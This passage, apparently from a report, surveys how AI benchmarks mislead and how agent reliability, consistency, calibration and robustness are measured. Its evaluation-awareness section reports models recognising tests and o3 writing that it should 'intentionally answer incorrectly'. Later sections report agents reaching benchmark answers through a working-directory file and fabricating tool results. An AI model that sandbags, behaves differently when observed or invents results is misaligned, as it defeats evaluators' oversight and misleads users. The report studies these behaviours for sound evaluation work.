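The most direct remedy for contamination is a sequestered test set, which the evaluator keeps secret so that developers cannot train on it. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), an organisation submits unpublished data and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them in its own closed environment and publishes the scores. The organisation learns how well the models perform its task without publishing the data or running the test itself.

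AITE began with three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons), 10,000 on checking variants in human genomes and 3,000 on recognising public-safety events in images. Each test has its own measure of error. At launch there were results for only one model, labelled "Example Model 1". NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases but gives no dates for the phases.

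Keeping test data secret doesn't make a test relevant to a particular use. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting a model's results on AITE's tasks to resemble its results on new data and tasks, but suggest that some generalisation may become possible with many more datasets. A hospital that does similar work could learn something from the genome test, but the building firm would learn nothing from it about how well a model handles invoices.

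Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders discovered the errors in τ-bench because they could read the tasks and the answer key. If an AITE dataset contained a wrong answer, a developer would see only a slightly lower score, so users have to rely on NIST and the data's owner to check the answers. A private company that runs a secret test asks for the same trust and may have commercial reasons to favour some customers. A compromise is to publish some tasks for inspection and hold back similar ones. A model that does much better on the published tasks than on the hidden ones has probably seen the published ones before.

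### Publishing the best of many results

Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 60%, and tests each on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Chance alone typically moves each score about 5 points up or down, so the highest of the ten scores will be about 67% or 68% on average. If the developer publishes only that score, readers will overestimate the model, even though no answers leaked and no score was falsified.

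Chatbot Arena is a public site that rates and ranks models by visitors' votes. Each visitor sends a question to two unnamed models and picks the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best rating by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes against the other model instead of half. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that testing even a few raised the best rating substantially.

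*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can fit their models to the formats and subjects that are popular on Chatbot Arena, even though its questions come from the public and there is no answer key to memorise. A bank would learn little from the resulting higher score about whether an agent can apply its lending rules.

One remedy is to publish every result. NIST says it will post scores for all the systems submitted to AITE and name the organisations that entered them. This works only when the evaluator controls the test. With a downloadable benchmark like τ-bench, a developer can run as many versions as it likes before announcing a score, and outsiders cannot count them.

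Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers in a field try to improve on one benchmark, they keep the techniques that raise its score and drop the rest. After a few years, the remaining techniques may suit that benchmark better than they suit the work it was meant to represent.

### When the best systems all score high

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Whether a benchmark is saturated can also depend on the test setup. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum with OpenAI's own settings but well below it with the Standard harness.

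Errors in a benchmark's tasks can cap scores well below 100%. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that faulty tasks limited scores on the original τ-bench to roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. A reader who saw an airline score of 68% would probably think the agent had much room to improve, when the score might have been close to the highest achievable.

Benchmark makers usually respond with harder tasks. τ³-Bench adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and the agent must find the relevant ones before acting. When Sierra released it, the best model succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, and on only 40% when it received the right documents at the start. The new tasks can separate the leading models again, at least for a while.

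But harder tasks don't help a company whose work is easy and whose main concern is rare mistakes. The building firm reads 10,000 invoices a month, so a 1% failure rate on simple ones means 100 wrong entries. It would learn more from a large set of ordinary invoices with carefully checked answers than from a few that most systems get wrong. Vendrow and colleagues found failures on primary-school maths, which suggests that a model that solves hard problems may still make mistakes on easy ones.

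### Models that recognise a test

Benchmarks rely on a system behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two situations apart "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark from a team that includes UK government researchers, explains that this ability can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences.

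Several studies suggest that models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its values and often identified their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recorded the internal activity of six models as they processed prompts from tests and from ordinary use. For each model, a simple classifier, called a linear probe, was trained on this activity to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at the best layer of every model would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

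The result shows that the models' internal activity carries information about whether a prompt comes from a test, but not that this information affects their behaviour. Test prompts may be tidier than real ones, and a probe could pick up that difference even if it had no effect on a model's answers.

Evidence of changed behaviour is harder to get, and some of it comes from what models write while they work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should "intentionally answer incorrectly". An evaluator who saw only the score would have concluded that the model didn't know enough physics.

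Kirgis and colleagues therefore want evaluators to read the records of test runs routinely. They accept that this is expensive and that the AI models needed to read long records make mistakes, but argue that finding one specific behaviour in a record is much easier than doing the original task. The approach works only if the model being tested writes down its reasons. Researchers have also experimented with "steering", which means altering a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it treat a test as real. However, the altered model is not quite the one customers will use.

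Whether an agent recognises a test matters more for some questions than for others. An agent that completes a difficult booking during a test has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. But good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence that the agent will keep to the refund policy when nobody is checking.

### What correlated scores leave open

Defenders of benchmarks reasonably reply that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even though the tasks, scorers and errors differ. That would be surprising if the scores were mostly noise or memorised answers, so they probably reflect some general ability. METR, too, says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models. The maintainers in its study accepted many more fixes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is consistent with the models' benchmark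 scores. A company that knows nothing else about two models should generally prefer the one with better scores across many tests.

The same correlation is a problem for benchmarks meant to measure something specific. Psychologists expect scores on two tests of the same trait to correlate strongly (convergent validity) and scores on tests of different traits to correlate less (discriminant validity). If scores on a benchmark for "following company policy" correlated as strongly with scores on maths benchmarks as with those on other policy benchmarks, it would mostly be another measure of general ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks and applies them to 56 AI benchmarks.

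Correlation also concerns whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as their performance in use, but a company usually needs to know how well a particular model will perform. The maintainers could have ranked the models exactly as the benchmark did and still rejected half of the fixes that passed. The building firm can correct 300 invoices a month, and knowing that it has the best of five systems doesn't tell it whether the monthly errors will stay below 300.

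Even a benchmark's ranking of models is less dependable when their abilities are close. Most benchmarks will show the large differences in ability between models released several years apart. But a buyer is usually choosing between two or three recent models of similar general ability, and widespread errors and vague instructions in a benchmark can reverse their ranking, as they did for GPT-5 in the airline case.

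Finally, models with similar scores can differ in a respect that matters to a particular user. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 τ-bench tasks in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break an airline's policy, and counted how often each agent granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had about the same benchmark score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

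## Does the system give the same result every time?

Two agents with the same benchmark score can also behave differently when they repeat a task, as the two invoice readers with 95% accuracy did. Suppose an airline runs two customer-service agents many times on each of ten requests, and both succeed in 90% of runs. The steady agent always handles the same nine requests correctly and gets the tenth wrong, while the erratic agent succeeds nine times in ten on every request.

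### Measuring repeated runs

Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. The chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* runs of a task is called pass@k, and the chance that it succeeds in all *k* runs is pass^k. If the runs are independent and the agent's success rate on a task is *p*, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. For the airline's two agents and eight runs, the results are:

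| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A programmer who can run an agent eight times and keep whichever fix passes the tests should use pass@k, and would prefer the erratic agent. But pass^k is the better measure for an airline that pays refunds as soon as the agent approves them.

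The last row uses a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Outcome consistency is the mean, over all tasks, of

(2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that approves the same valid refund in three attempts out of five scores 0.04.

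Outcome consistency means little without accuracy, because an agent that always fails counts as consistent. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded in 16.7% of runs and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 66.5% accuracy scored 0.69. Accuracy also limits how low the score can go. An agent with average accuracy *a* cannot score below (2*a* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, so the erratic agent is as inconsistent as a 90% agent can be.

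The researchers got this formula wrong at first. They used a variance estimate meant for inferring a large population from a small sample, which was too big, so every task with mixed results scored 0, even one the agent solved four times out of five. Four readers noticed the mistake, and a task solved four times out of five now scores 0.36. Some error remains when there are few runs, because an erratic agent can succeed five times in a row by luck. With five runs per task, the airline's erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

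### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses the next fragment of text. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable fragment. The same request should then always produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A large model does an enormous number of these additions for every fragment, and the chips that run it split the work into parts that can finish in a different order each time. The split can also depend on how many other customers' requests the server is processing.

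These differences are tiny, but when two fragments are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model selects. The model then continues from a different text. An agent may search for a slightly different phrase, get different results and take different steps from then on.

Results can vary for other reasons too. Developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, generally don't let users set the temperature. In τ-bench, the simulated customer's replies can change between runs, and web pages can change as well.

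### Knowing when to check an answer

An unreliable system is easier to tolerate if it flags probable mistakes for its users. For example, the building firm's invoice reader could attach a confidence score to every total it enters.

Calibration is the match between confidence and results. If the system is well calibrated, about 90% of the totals it reports with 90% confidence are right. Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Subtracting this average from 1 gives a score where higher is better.

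A firm with a well-calibrated system can decide what to check by comparing costs. If a check costs £1 of a clerk's time and an uncorrected error costs £20, checking saves money whenever the chance of an error is above 5%, so the clerk should check every total with a confidence below 95%. This rule fails if the system is overconfident. If only 70% of the totals marked 96% were right, the clerk would skip them and the firm would lose an average of £6 on each.

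Discrimination is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Discrimination matters most when the amount of checking is fixed. If the clerks have time to check only 300 invoices a month, they can check the 300 with the lowest confidence. The confidence figures need not be accurate as long as they put the invoices in the right order.

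The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system gets its best expected score by giving its true probability of being right. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better. Here are two systems that each get seven totals out of ten right:

| Measure | 70% confidence for every total | 95% for right totals, 30% for wrong ones |
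|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | no better than guessing | 1.00 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The system that always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk with time to check only three invoices wouldn't know which three to pick. With the other system, the clerk would find all three errors.

### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and people typically answer over 90% of them correctly. The team used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no errors.

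Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request, with typos, abbreviations and broken sentences like those of real users. They made tool calls fail at random. They changed the format of the data, for example by renaming fields or switching from a 24-hour clock to a 12-hour one. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A model judge checked the records for broken rules, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check.

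The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

- consistency, which combines outcome consistency with how similar the agent's actions and its use of resources were from run to run
- predictability, which is 1 minus the Brier score
- robustness, which compares accuracy under each kind of change with normal accuracy.

The researchers report rule-following separately, as "safety", because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average score.

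Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Those two ranges are not directly comparable, because some parts of the reliability score had little room to rise. For instance, most models already scored close to 1 on two of the three robustness tests. The outcome consistency scores are better evidence, since they run from 0.55 to 0.87 and no agent was near the top of the scale. At a score of 0.87, about 8% of pairs of runs on the same task ended differently, compared with about 28% at 0.55.

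The agents tended to use the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of resources also varied between runs, especially on GAIA. In the overall results, the typical spread in cost, time and similar measures was roughly 20% to 40% of the average, which makes budgeting harder.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more. Another likely reason is that weak models fail some tasks every time, which counts as consistency.

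### Confidence and rule-keeping

Calibration improved much more than consistency. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed, while the confidence of recent models, particularly the Claude models, was closer to their real success rates. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, however, every model remained severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did somewhat better.

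Discrimination improved less. It generally rose on τ-bench, but it started so low that most models' confidence was still not a useful guide to which answers were right. On GAIA, confidence was a better guide, but discrimination did not improve noticeably over time and fell in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, so an airline that used this agent's confidence to decide which cases to send to staff would do hardly better than picking them at random.

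These results apply to one simple way of getting a confidence figure: asking the agent. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because ordinary customers of commercial models can use it. A separate model that reads the whole record might do better but would cost more to run. A predictor trained on past successes and failures might also do better.

The newest models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. GPT-4o judged the violations, so some counts may be wrong. An airline would still need to review the rare serious cases one by one.

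Faults in the tests affected the reliability scores as well as the accuracy. When the researchers used all 50 airline tasks, including the flawed ones, nearly all the agents looked less predictable. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from copies of the benchmark online, and it blocked this access before the final results. Another bug had made every task with an Excel file fail. Such a bug lowers accuracy but can raise outcome consistency, because the agent fails every time.

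### Rephrased requests and failing tools

Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The tracker's 15 agents average 0.97 when tools fail, 0.95 when data formats change and 0.86 when requests are paraphrased. With a score of 0.86, an agent that normally succeeds 80% of the time would succeed about 69% of the time on paraphrased requests.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but struggle when a request is reworded. Most of the harm from paraphrasing occurred on GAIA. In τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few possible actions, such as cancelling a booking. In GAIA, where agents search the open web, a slight misreading can lead to an entirely different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

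But the tool failures may have been much milder than they sound. The software made 20% of calls fail at first. In the pseudocode that the researchers published, however, the test software itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. If the experiment followed this code, the share of calls in which the agent actually saw an error was

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

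or about one call in 50. An agent that makes ten calls would usually not meet a single error.

Some paraphrases may also have changed the requests more than intended, since a model wrote them and could have lost details. One published example, which used a stronger setting than the main results, turns "3 checked bags" into "a few bags with me", which an airline agent could reasonably take to mean hand luggage. So the experiment shows that rewording can cause failures in many models, but it is weak evidence that rewording generally matters more than tool faults.

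### Does enough ability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should not simply make models more capable and expect reliability to follow. They accept that a system that never makes mistakes is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time, but they say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

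Accuracy sets a lower limit on outcome consistency. At 99% accuracy, the score can't fall below 0.96, but at 80%, the accuracy of the tracker's best agent, it could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. In practice, the tracker's four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome consistency scores, between 0.81 and 0.87. A buyer who chooses by accuracy will therefore tend to get a more consistent agent, but can't count on getting one that can detect its own failures.

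The newest models in the experiment date from the first half of 2026. More capable models have come out since, and they may well be more consistent on these tasks. Consistency would still be in question on harder tasks that the agents sometimes fail.

Another objection is that variation can be useful. A tool for brainstorming should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent. Rabanser and colleagues agree and suggest that users leave out any measure that conflicts with their purpose.

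Variation can even help reduce errors. If the airline ran its erratic agent three times on each request and took the majority decision, the success rate would rise from 90% to 97.2%. Voting would not help the steady agent, which would get the tenth request wrong all three times. The 97.2% figure assumes that the runs fail independently, but Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the real gain could be much smaller. The airline would also have to take the vote before the agent changed a booking or paid any money.

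How much consistency a user needs depends on whether someone checks the output before it takes effect. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but inadequate when it acts alone. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes partly because programmers look at the code before using it.

Pan and colleagues would set a stricter standard than repeated success. They think a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence that no longer counts once the system changes. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid, and they count it as a success when a system recognises a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. τ-bench's scorer doesn't check the reasoning, and in most cases it doesn't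 check whether the agent was right to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure reliability in the classical engineering sense, which is the probability of working without failure for a stated period. Measuring that would require specifying which tasks the agent will meet and how often, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose agent.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

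The non-profit METR measures how an agent's chance of success changes with the length of a task, using a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those percentages. Both describe the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works.

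A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that the agent always solves the same half of the two-hour tasks, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it fell between the airline's steady and erratic agents.

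Asking for 80% success shortens the horizon a great deal:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h |

The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from a forum post by tdko, and the second row comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the 50% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, gives the 80% figure. METR enlarged its task set in early 2026, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

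Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. A commenter on the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* found this odd because the two had previously risen together. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon had caught up. Part of the pattern may be noise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used.

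Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success gives readers no information about reliable performance, and asks for figures at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, and extending it from GPT-5's 50% and 80% points gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests how short the tasks would have to be. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar upward trend. That is plausible given how far the 80% horizon has risen, but nobody has measured it.

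METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In the original paper, the 50% horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

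Success rates on real work look very different from those on METR's tasks. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, Naam estimates that the task length for 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. One reason for the gap is that METR times people who are new to a project, and a company's own experts may do the same work up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a result that a program can check, while many of employees' requests to agents have neither.

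## How is behaviour under unusual conditions tested?

Employees also vary the wording of a request and the order of its instructions, and they paste in text in other languages. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, measured how such changes affect 11 language models doing office work. On average, reordering the parts of a prompt affected the answers more than spelling mistakes and rewording did.

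Testers try four kinds of departure from normal conditions. The input may be reworded or degraded. The data may come from a different place, time or group of people than the data the system was built on, which is called natural distribution shift. Tools and surroundings may fail, as when a database stops responding. And an adversary may choose inputs to cause a mistake. Testers create the cases differently for each kind, but they usually divide performance under the change by normal performance, as Rabanser and colleagues did. This ratio doesn't show how well the system performed to begin with. A system that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, while one that falls from 90% to 72% scores only 0.8, even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

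### Reworded and degraded input

Bogavelli and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow started from 420 IT problems, such as a proxy server that blocks file synchronisation. GPT-4.1 turned each problem into material for four tasks: summarising a support case, summarising a chat, answering a question from documents, and copying details from a message into a form. The researchers then changed one thing in the prompt at a time. A model judge compared each new answer with the answer to the original prompt, so no answer key was needed. If the content differed, the researchers also compared the quality of the two answers.

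The robustness score is

score = 1 − *C* × *Q*

where *C* is the share of pairs whose content differs and *Q* is the share of those pairs whose quality differs too. If the content differs in 50 pairs out of 100, and the quality in 15 of those 50, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 on the scale that the researchers use.

They also sent each model the same prompt twice. The average score was then 94.3, because the models varied even when nothing had changed. Only the drop below that baseline can count as an effect of the changes:

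| What changed | Average score | Drop from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3 | |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone or wording | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Output format, such as JSON or XML | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Input in one language, answer in another | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Whole task in another language | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 18.0 |

The formula counts improvements as well as declines, so a score of 76.3 doesn't mean that 24% of the answers got worse. Translation errors may explain part of the drop in other languages, since language models translated the support cases and chats and nobody checked the translations. GPT-4.1 wrote the data and judged most of the answers, and it was also one of the models tested, where it came second.

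The averages hide failures that would matter a lot to some users. Ministral 3 8B came third overall but scored only 58 when it had to answer in YAML, a format that other programs read. Gemma 3 12B produced no valid XML. A company that feeds a model's answers into other software should therefore test the model in the exact format it uses.

Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that training can matter more than size. The comparison between Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 8 billion parameters, is the better support for this. Averaged over the five kinds of change, Ministral lost about 11 points from its baseline and Llama lost about 28. Bogavelli and colleagues also point out that Ministral scored higher overall than GPT OSS 120B, which is about 15 times larger. But Ministral started from a higher baseline, 98.3 against 93.5, and the larger model lost less from its own, about 9 points.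 The larger model's results also varied widely between runs, so ranking the two by either overall score or points lost is doubtful.

Any such test depends on which changes count as harmless. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these permitted changes must be defined before anyone can claim robustness, and that they are hard to define for text. Counting the altered words doesn't work well, because inserting "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase may change nearly every word. Testers can instead use a second model to convert the original and altered texts into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, but the result then depends on the second model, particularly in specialised fields. *perturber* (2026) offers a catalogue of 68 precisely defined text changes, so two studies that use it to test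 with typos at least apply the same typos.

Published results differ partly because researchers change the test inputs in different ways. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words lowered models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging the grammar lowered them by 1.6. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that paraphrases by a language model were fairly harmless and that some raised scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that paraphrases considerably worsened agents' performance, but their paraphrases included typos and broken sentences.

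The effect on rankings is also disputed. *perturber* cites a 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single change reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, however, the ranking on MMLU stayed highly stable. Both results could be right if the first study compared models that were closer in ability.

### Data from somewhere else

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not, as when the building firm's invoices arrive as phone photographs instead of scans. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, for example between a general hospital and a cancer clinic, which sees a higher share of tumours. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a new tax rule changes which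 figure the firm must record. Concept shift can make a system wrong after release even if its inputs look the same.

Researchers test for natural shift with data from places or periods that they kept out of training. WILDS, a 2021 collection of such datasets, covers real differences, such as those between hospitals. One of its datasets, Camelyon17, contains tissue images in which a classifier must find cancer that has spread. The classifier might learn the colour of one hospital's stain and then fail on slides from another hospital.

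Researchers still test models on data that differ from the training data. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compared an ordinary image network with a version that treats an image consistently when it is rotated by a quarter turn, which suits tissue slides because they have no natural top. On slides from hospitals outside the training data, the modified network was 2.25 points more accurate overall and did better on nine slides out of ten. The largest gain on one slide was 8.81 points, so a particular hospital could learn little about its own results from the average. For another test, with photographs of dogs, the researchers first removed 501 images that appeared in both the original dataset and the supposedly new one. If these images had stayed in, part of the test would not have measured shift.

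Researchers also still use older tests for ordinary photographs, based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. ImageNet-C, from 2019, adds computer-generated noise, blur and weather effects to those pictures. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses several sets of pictures without these added effects. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure, ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, and ImageNet-A contains real photographs chosen because a standard classifier got them wrong. Because of that selection, ImageNet-A is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a classifier fails on new pictures, which it exaggerates.

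*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* uses the usual ratio to measure robustness. An alternative is to compare a model's accuracy on the shifted pictures with the accuracy expected from its normal score. When models differ in normal accuracy, the two measures can produce different rankings.

Passing a test under one unusual condition is weak evidence that a model will cope with another. *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026) tested models that steer robots by camera. Two of the simpler models, GNM and ViNT, navigated reliably when the researchers disturbed the camera images, while models built on a more complex technique were fragile. On snow, GNM finished closest to its goal, but ViNT stopped early after mistakenly detecting that it had arrived. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models that answer questions about pictures may do much worse on medical images, charts and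 screenshots than on the everyday photographs in most benchmarks.

### Failing tools and surroundings

Fault injection is the deliberate breaking of parts of a system. Netflix developed a well-known form of it, chaos engineering, in which a company causes failures in its own live systems to see whether they recover. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied the idea to AI agents. The tester places a small program between the agent and its tools, and the program passes most calls through but delays, blocks or alters others.

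The difficulty is choosing realistic faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) bases its faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. GPT-4o sorted the reported failures by what had gone wrong and how long it lasted. In the resulting mix, 71% of the faults produce an explicit error message, 19% return a wrong or malformed result without warning, and 10% cause a delay or no reply. About 91% are permanent, meaning that once they start, they recur on every matching call.

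The researchers ran 25 tasks with two open models of different sizes and three agent frameworks, repeating each combination three times. They compared runs with faults to runs in which the program in the middle was present but changed nothing. With faults, a model judge's average score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, or 40% of the normal score. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. Both models come from the same family, so this is weak evidence about size in general.

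A ratio of 0.40 is far worse than the 0.97 that Rabanser and colleagues found for failing tools, but most failures in their test probably disappeared on a retry. Permanent faults can make a task impossible. If the only tool with access to flight times never works again, even a perfect agent can only tell the customer that the information is unavailable. The drop therefore reflects both poor recovery and tasks that no agent could have finished. Iannillo and colleagues accept that public bug reports contain too many lasting faults, since people seldom report a glitch that goes away. They describe their mix of faults as a stress test. It matches how common each type of fault is in the reports, but not how often tools fail in use.

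Their results also show why a tester should check whether the agent used its tools. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without proper evidence from a tool. This also happened in 21 of the 450 comparison runs, so the faults were not the main cause.

Faults that give no warning are especially hard to handle. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes invented results even when they received an error message. When a tool silently returned only part of a list, the agent received no error message at all. The paper also reports that in *ReliabilityBench*, agents that reflected on their mistakes coped worse with combined stresses than agents with a simpler design.

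A developer who finds such a failure needs to know what caused it, which is hard because an agent's runs vary even when nothing has been changed. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that records a normal run, then reruns the agent with every tool response the same except one. If the agent goes wrong, the altered response is the likely cause. After a repair, the developer can replay the same fault to test the repair.

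Changes in surroundings matter most for robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, separates changes made before a task starts from changes triggered while the robot is working. For example, moving a cup beforehand tests whether the robot can deal with a new layout, while moving it as the hand approaches tests whether the robot notices and adjusts.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

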